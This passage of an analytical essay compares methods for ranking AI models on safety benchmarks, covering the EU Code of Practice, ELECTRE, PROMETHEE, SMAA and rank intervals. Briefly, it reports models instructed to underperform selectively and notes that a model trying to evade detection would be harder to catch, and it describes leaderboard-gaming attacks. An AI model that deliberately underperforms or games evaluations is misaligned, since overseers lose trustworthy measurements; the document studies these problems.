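A moves ahead of C, whose average is 81.7, but jailbreak attempts now succeed 22% of the time instead of 10%. Each round raises the average as long as jailbreak resistance has less than 1.5 times the weight of harmless requests. Ranking models by their lowest score wouldn't discourage the developer either, because A's lowest score is still its 70 for privacy.

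GPT-5 shows the same pattern, with a higher total than GPT-4o but a lower privacy score. Two models can differ in this way for many reasons, so this doesn't mean OpenAI was training for a better total.

The choice of formula can also reward a model that has learned nothing. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

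F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.690, outscoring five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. A developer who trained for F1 could therefore improve a model's score by making it raise more false alarms.

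Developers can also train on the benchmark's own tasks. This can raise a model's total without improving it on anything else.

Answers to individual questions can reveal some kinds of gaming that a total score hides. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones may have a normal total but a very unusual pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious on only some questions. A statistical check of the models' answers caught at least 80% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. But these models were following a simple instruction, so one trying to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

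### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's code

European regulation already uses a safety comparison that doesn't require a full ranking. According to the European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary code that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers only the most advanced models and reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

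The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the test, which companies apply separately to each systemic risk. The risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
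2. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, for example in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The second condition is close to dominance, but equal scores are enough, so the new model doesn't have to be better on anything. The other two conditions call for an overall judgement. Low scores count as safer because these benchmarks measure what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text, says they measure general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk.

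Suppose a reference model scores 70 on general capability, 40 on biology and 50 on hacking, and a new model scores 70, 35 and 55. The two models would have the same average score. Under the Code, the new model could qualify for biological risk, if it also meets the other two conditions, but probably not for cyberattacks, because its lower biology score can't make up for its higher hacking score.

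The company could therefore skip independent external evaluations for biological risk but would normally still need them for cyberattacks. If the new model were among its most capable, the company would also normally have to update its safety report every six months, because the exemption from these updates requires the model to qualify for every identified risk. A company that uses the provision must explain in the report how the model meets the conditions.

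If two models are incomparable, a regulator doesn't have to count either as safer, and the ordinary duties apply. This is a sensible default, since leaving a pair unranked means only some extra testing. A leaderboard, however, has to put one of the models first.

The Code is less strict than exact dominance. Companies may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, although they must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Small increases could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to limit this, because a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has skipped part of that assessment.

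Companies also need detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes they have for their own models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and uses similar safeguards for the two smaller models, it has little more to do for them. Dominance is also most likely to hold between models in the same family, since both ordered pairs in aiXamine's table were between Qwen3.5 models.

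The second condition's main weakness is that lower capability doesn't guarantee lower risk. A small model may know less about weapons but be much easier to jailbreak. The third condition covers such differences, but only if the company knows about them or should have foreseen their effects. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. This gives some support to using capability as a warning sign, but a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions.

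Another, less precise exemption in the same chapter frees a company from the chapter's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The chapter doesn't specify how to compare two models when each is better than the other at something. If "inferior" means worse on every benchmark, one higher score would be enough to lose the exemption. If it means worse overall, a company could point to a lower score on an overall measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, even if its model were better at hacking than any model available for download.

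## Ways to report results without forcing a full ranking

A public report that leaves some models unranked still has to give readers something to act on. The GSD-front, the Smith set and model portfolios each provide a shortlist of models. Other methods rank as many pairs of models as they can and make their assumptions explicit.

### ELECTRE: enough support and no veto

Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the French consultancy SEMA developed ELECTRE in the mid-1960s, after they ran into problems using weighted sums to compare new business activities. It is a family of methods based on a relation called outranking. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, describe a simple version in which model x outranks model y if it meets two conditions:

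1. The measures on which x is at least as good as y, ignoring small deficits, carry at least a share λ of the total weight.
2. On no measure does x trail y by more than a veto threshold.

If only one of two models outranks the other, that model is better. If each outranks the other, they are tied, and if neither does, they are incomparable.

We can apply this to the three models from the opening example. A scores 90 on jailbreak resistance, 70 on privacy and 80 on harmless requests answered. B scores 85, 60 and 75, and C scores 70, 80 and 95. Suppose the three measures have equal weight, λ is 60%, deficits of up to two points don't count, and the veto threshold is 18 points.

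| Claim | Weight in favour | Largest deficit | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A outranks B | 100% | None | Yes |
| B outranks A | 0% | 10 | No |
| A outranks C | 33% | 15 | No |
| C outranks A | 67% | 20 | No, because of the veto |
| B outranks C | 33% | 20 | No |
| C outranks B | 67% | 15 | Yes |

A and C are both better than B but incomparable with each other. Dominance alone couldn't rank B and C, but ELECTRE ranks C higher because the criteria that favor C carry enough weight and its 15-point deficit on jailbreak resistance is too small for a veto.

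The result depends heavily on the veto threshold. With a threshold of 12 points, C no longer outranks B, and the only relation left is that A dominates B. With a threshold of 25, C outranks A as well as B, which gives the full ranking C, A, B.

In *ELECTRE-Score*, Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019) acknowledge that outranking can be intransitive, perhaps quite often. Raising λ reduces this problem but leaves fewer pairs ranked. Suppose there are no ties and every deficit counts. If x outranks y, y outranks z and z outranks x, each measure can support at most two of these three claims. At least one claim therefore has no more than two-thirds of the weight behind it, so a λ above two-thirds rules out cycles of three models.

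### PROMETHEE: netting out wins and losses

Jean-Pierre Brans introduced PROMETHEE in 1982. It turns each gap between two models into a degree of preference from 0 to 1. In the version that Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2013) use in *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods*, a lead of d points on a measure counts as

- 0 if d is at most q;
- (d − q)/(p − q) if d is between q and p;
- 1 if d is at least p.

With q = 2 and p = 12, for example, a lead of seven points counts as 0.5. The weighted average of these degrees over all the measures is π(x, y), the strength of the case for x over y. With equal weights, the six values for our models are:

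| | Over A | Over B | Over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for A | – | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Case for B | 0 | – | 0.33 |
| Case for C | 0.60 | 0.67 | – |

A model's positive flow is the average degree to which it is preferred to the other models, and its negative flow is the average degree to which they are preferred to it.

| Model | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
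| B | 0.17 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one model above another only if its positive flow is at least as high and its negative flow is at least as low, and at least one of the two flows differs. A and C both rank above B, but A and C are incomparable because C has the higher positive flow and A has the lower negative flow. PROMETHEE II subtracts each model's negative flow from its positive flow and ranks C first, A second and B third.

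PROMETHEE I and ELECTRE both leave A and C unranked here, but ELECTRE uses only the scores of A and C, while PROMETHEE I's result also depends on B. Without B, C would have a positive flow of 0.60 and a negative flow of 0.33, A would have the reverse, and C would rank first. With only two models, the positive flow of one is the negative flow of the other, so PROMETHEE I can never find them incomparable, which makes it a poor test of whether two safety profiles conflict.

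PROMETHEE also has no veto, as *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) points out. C already trails both rivals by more than 12 points on jailbreak resistance, so its score there could fall from 70 to 0 without changing any number in either table. This is a serious weakness when the criterion measures a severe harm.

With certain settings, PROMETHEE II also gives the same order as rules that leaderboards already use. If the measures have equal weight and p and q are both zero, it gives the same order as the Borda count. If q is zero and p is larger than every gap, it gives the same order as the average score.

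Neither family has caught on for public rankings. The 2026 review knows of no official composite indicator that uses ELECTRE or PROMETHEE.

### Ranging over the weights

Both methods still need one set of weights. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) uses many sets and reports how often each model ranks in each position. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) traces SMAA to work published in 1998. The random weightings in aiXamine are a partial version of SMAA.

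With two measures, we can do the calculation by hand. For the four invented models K, L, M and N from the comparison of averaging formulas, let w be the weight on jailbreak resistance and 1 − w the weight on harmless requests. K scores 99 and 62, so its weighted average is 99w + 62(1 − w), or 62 + 37w. The other averages are 65 + 30w for L, 69 + 19w for M and 75 for N.

When w is 0, the order is N, M, L, K. When w is 1, it is K, L, M, N. Each pair switches order once in between:

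- M overtakes N at 31.6%.
- L overtakes N at 33.3% and M at 36.4%.
- K overtakes N at 35.1%, M at 38.9% and L at 42.9%.

If every value of w is equally likely, the lengths of the intervals between these points give the share of weightings that put each model in each place:

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless requests | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 99 | 62 | 57.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 35.1% |
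| L | 95 | 65 | 6.5% | 60.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| M | 88 | 69 | 4.8% | 34.1% | 61.1% | 0% |
| N | 75 | 75 | 31.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.9% |

K comes first most often but comes last under more than a third of the weightings. L rarely comes first and never comes last, so it may suit a buyer who is unsure about the weights. As with aiXamine's random weightings, these percentages are not probabilities that a model is safest.

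#### Restricting the weights

A buyer who can't give exact weights may still be able to give a range. Suppose w is between 40% and 60%. If one model is ahead of another at both ends of that range, it is ahead throughout, because the gap between their weighted averages changes linearly with w.

| Weight on jailbreak resistance | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76.8 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
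| 60% | 84.2 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 75.0 |

K and L both beat M, and M beats N. Only K and L are still unranked against each other, although no model dominated any other before we restricted the weights. Corrente and colleagues call a model necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every permitted weighting, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. With more than two measures and linear limits on the weights, we check the corners of the permitted region instead of the two ends of a range. The same check works for PROMETHEE II because its net flows are also linear in the weights, as *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) notes. Random sampling is less reliable because it can miss the few weightings under which a model loses.

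Corrente and colleagues also combine SMAA with PROMETHEE. In their invented example, a dean has to award one scholarship to one of eight students, and the program draws 100,000 sets of weights that fit two preferences the dean has stated. The two strongest candidates are students 3 and 7:

| Method | Student 3 ahead | Student 7 ahead | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMETHEE I | 35.7% | 39.2% | 25.1% |
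| PROMETHEE II | 53.6% | 46.4% | – |

Student 7 is ahead of student 3 more often when the two can be left unranked, but student 3 is ahead more often under PROMETHEE II, which ranks them in every case. Student 3 finishes fourth or lower under about 10% of the weightings, while student 7 never finishes below third. A cautious dean could reasonably choose student 7, even though student 3 comes first more often.

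### Benchmarks that let users request weights

A benchmark could also let each user choose the weights and see which model comes first. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, find that this can make the benchmark less reliable. Developers can use the feedback to tune their next models to the test questions, which raises scores without making the models better.

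If a leaderboard uses one fixed set of weights, developers can limit this problem by responding only to clear new records. But different weights produce different records. If K, L, M and N enter in that order, only K ever leads under equal weights, but each of the four leads under some set of weights when it enters. Each new leader can reveal a little more about the hidden questions.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large the test set must be, in the worst case, to keep the best scores accurate after k submissions. The required size grows in proportion to log k if the number of measures is fixed, and in proportion to √k if the number of measures is at least a certain multiple of log k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

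They also attacked four real benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that sends every question to one of two existing models. The attack submitted thousands of random routers, kept those that the feedback favoured, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. In one version, the feedback gave the full profile of every router that no earlier submission dominated. In the other, it gave only new records for the average score. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the original questions but not on new ones:

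| Benchmark | Feedback on profiles | Feedback on the average |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the new questions. This is strong evidence that detailed feedback can be abused, but not that it usually is. The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, and Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

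Buyers need the profiles, so hiding them would be a poor solution for safety. A benchmark can instead limit which weights users may request. If users can rank models on only one measure at a time, the required test set reaches the √k scale only when there are about as many measures as submissions. Regularly replacing the questions should also help, because an attacker learns about particular questions.

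### Rank intervals and tiers

Some reports leave models unranked because there is too little data. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, give each model a range of possible ranks. Among M models, the range runs from

1 + (number of models shown to be better)

to

M − (number of models shown to be worse).

If a leaderboard has ten models, and two are demonstrably better than a given model and five are demonstrably worse, that model's rank is between 3 and 5. The same comparisons can sort models into tiers. A model is in tier 1 if no other model is demonstrably better. Any other model is one tier below the lowest-tier model shown to be better than it. A model in tier 3 therefore can't rank higher than third, but a model can be in tier 1 just because there is too little data about it.

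#### Noise and incomparability

Khosravi and Huo assume that each model has a single true score, so a complete ranking exists, possibly with ties. The comparisons they certify form a partial order, so their report can look just like a dominance diagram, but more data would reveal more of the complete ranking.

Suppose two models truly resist 80.0% and 79.5% of jailbreaks. A tester would need about 50,000 separate prompts per model for a gap of that size to typically be statistically significant. For models A and C, 500 prompts per measure would be enough to establish all three gaps, but A and C would still be incomparable.

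A report can separate these cases by testing each measure on its own, with a correction for the number of tests:

| Statistically significant leads | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| One model leads on every measure | It dominates the other |
| Each model leads on at least one measure | The two are incomparable |
| Anything else | Unresolved |

GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 are probably unresolved, because Grok's leads are so small.

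Overlapping ranges can also come from conflicting measures. Figueira and colleagues compare five possible hotel sites with reference profiles worth between 0 and 100 points. The first site is better than the profile worth 33 and worse than those worth 83, but neither better nor worse than those in between. Its range is therefore 33 to 83, and more precise data about the site might not narrow it.

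#### What the guarantee covers

A 95% interval for one model's rank can be wrong 5% of the time, so a table of 20 such intervals would contain one error on average. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes these separate intervals from simultaneous ones, which are wider but have a 95% chance of all being right. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also constructs simultaneous intervals. Leaderboards should report simultaneous intervals because readers look at many models at once.

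Repeatedly checking the results causes further errors. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their own method.

The method can be pictured as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, on every question, bets a small part of it that model x will outscore model y. If x is no better than y, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method starts with all possible orderings of the models and removes an ordering once the bets that should fail under it have made 20 units on average. It then reports only what the remaining orderings agree on.

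Khosravi and Huo applied this method to the top 20 of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, it could rank half of the pairs and sort the models into about three tiers. Halfway through the science test ARC-Challenge, it could rank almost none of the pairs. By the end, it could rank 99% of the pairs on MMLU and 82% on ARC-Challenge. These figures concern scores on the complete benchmark and don't show how the models would do on other tasks.

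#### New questions or new subjects

The width of an interval also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, the models' ranks were clearly distinct, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could each have been fourth.

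The extra width comes from real differences between subjects, with one model better at some and another better at others. The same kind of variation makes models incomparable, but an interval around an average rank can make it look like noise.

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) report two kinds of interval. One gives a model's possible ranks on one task, and the other predicts its rank on a new task. To build the second, they calculate the model's interval for each task, sort the lower and upper limits separately, and cut off the most extreme ones. Adding questions should narrow the first kind, but in simulations, adding tasks did not narrow the second, because models' true ranks differ from task to task.

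The prediction assumes that new tasks resemble a random sample from the same source as the old ones. This assumption is plausible for languages or school subjects, but not for jailbreak resistance, privacy and over-refusal, which testers choose because each matters in its own right.

### Analysing many partial orders at once

If a tester compares models in several languages or settings, each language or setting produces its own partial order. Rodemann and Blocher look for the most typical order and for outliers instead of averaging the orders. They use union-free generic depth, which extends the idea of a median to partial orders.

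The method starts from small sets of observed orders. A partial order lies between the orders in a set if it contains every pairwise ranking they all share and each of its own rankings appears in at least one of them. For example, if one order contains only the ranking of A above B, and another contains only A above C, four partial orders lie between them: those two, the one with A above both B and C, and the one with no rankings. An order's depth is the share of sets whose orders it lies between, weighted by how often each observed order occurs. The calculation leaves out sets that add nothing new or that smaller sets can replace.

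Rodemann and Blocher compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and momentum on eight training problems. The deepest, or most typical, order had a depth of 0.65 and was the only one that occurred more than once. It ranked all three optimizers, so a method that allows for incomparable items can still produce a full ranking. The least typical order, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older type of network on the text of *War and Peace*. Plain SGD beat the other two there, although both are refinements of it. Rodemann and Blocher suspect the network's age is the reason, since the other seven problems use more modern designs.

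With only eight problems, adding or removing one could change these depths considerably. An unusual order also isn't necessarily wrong. If a model's safety ranking is typical in 20 languages but unusual in Hausa, a buyer in northern Nigeria should care most about the Hausa ranking.

### Minimum standards before a choice

Many buyers don't need a ranking of every model. They can set minimum scores for the harms they consider critical, discard the models that fall short, and choose among the rest by whatever else matters to them.

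Suppose a buyer using aiXamine's top 20 requires at least 85 on jailbreak resistance and 70 on privacy. Nine models meet the first standard, but only three also meet the second:

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy | Harmless requests | Code security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91.9 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 80.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 87.7 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 78.2 |

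A buyer who wants few needless refusals would choose Claude-4.5, and one who wants secure code would choose gpt-oss-120B. Neither needs to decide how many jailbreaks are as bad as one privacy leak. If the chosen model has the highest score on some measure among the models that meet the minimum standards, with no ties, it is always on the Pareto front, because any model that dominated it would also meet those standards and score higher on that measure.

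The main weakness is the sharp cut-off. GPT-5 scores 69.4 on privacy, just below the minimum of 70. If the minimum were 69, GPT-5 would qualify, and its score of 87.9 on harmless requests would make it the first buyer's choice instead of Claude-4.5. A careful buyer could accept only models that exceed the minimum by more than the margin of error, but this favours the models that testers have examined most thoroughly.

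ELECTRE TRI makes the cut-off more flexible. It sorts options into categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by checking whether they outrank a reference profile. In an example from Bouyssou and colleagues, the reference profile is (8, 7, 5) on three scales from 0 to 10. An option scoring 7, 6 and 2 is acceptable, even though it is below the reference on every scale, because the one-point deficits are small enough to ignore and the three-point deficit isn't large enough to rule the option out. If the last score falls to 1.5, the option becomes unacceptable.

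This flexibility is useful for ordinary qualities, but it defeats the purpose of a minimum standard for a critical harm. If there is a limit on how much a model may help with biological weapons, being nearly good enough on two other measures should not affect whether the model meets that limit.

### The costs of leaving models unranked

A list of undominated models is often too long to be useful. aiXamine's front, for example, includes 19 of the top 20 models. Restricted weights, vetoes and minimum standards shorten the list, but they add judgements that some buyers may reject.

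Partial orders are also harder to read than a numbered list, but a report can be easier to read if it answers a narrower question. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), for example, sorts models into those that are certainly in the top K, those that certainly aren't, and those for which the data are inconclusive. Answering a narrower question can also take less computation. Khosravi and Huo determined whether each of 395 models was in the top three on MMLU with only 6.2% of the computation of a full evaluation, because they could stop testing most models early.

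When a report names no overall winner, developers can advertise whichever measure suits them. In aiXamine's table, eight of the 20 models, from five developers, have the highest score on at least one measure, counting ties. Each of those developers could truthfully claim to have the best model for some aspect of safety. A single ranking prevents this, although developers can still choose which leaderboard to cite. Showing the complete profile next to any claim about one measure would make selective advertising easier to spot.

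Thresholds and vetoes are value judgements, just as weights are. A tester who knew the scores of A, B and C could put C first by raising the veto threshold from 18 to 25 points, or keep C level with A by leaving it at 18. Publishing the thresholds before the tests, with a reason for each, would make it harder to choose them to get a particular result. They still wouldn't be neutral, because someone has to decide how large a weakness must be before no other strength can make up for it.
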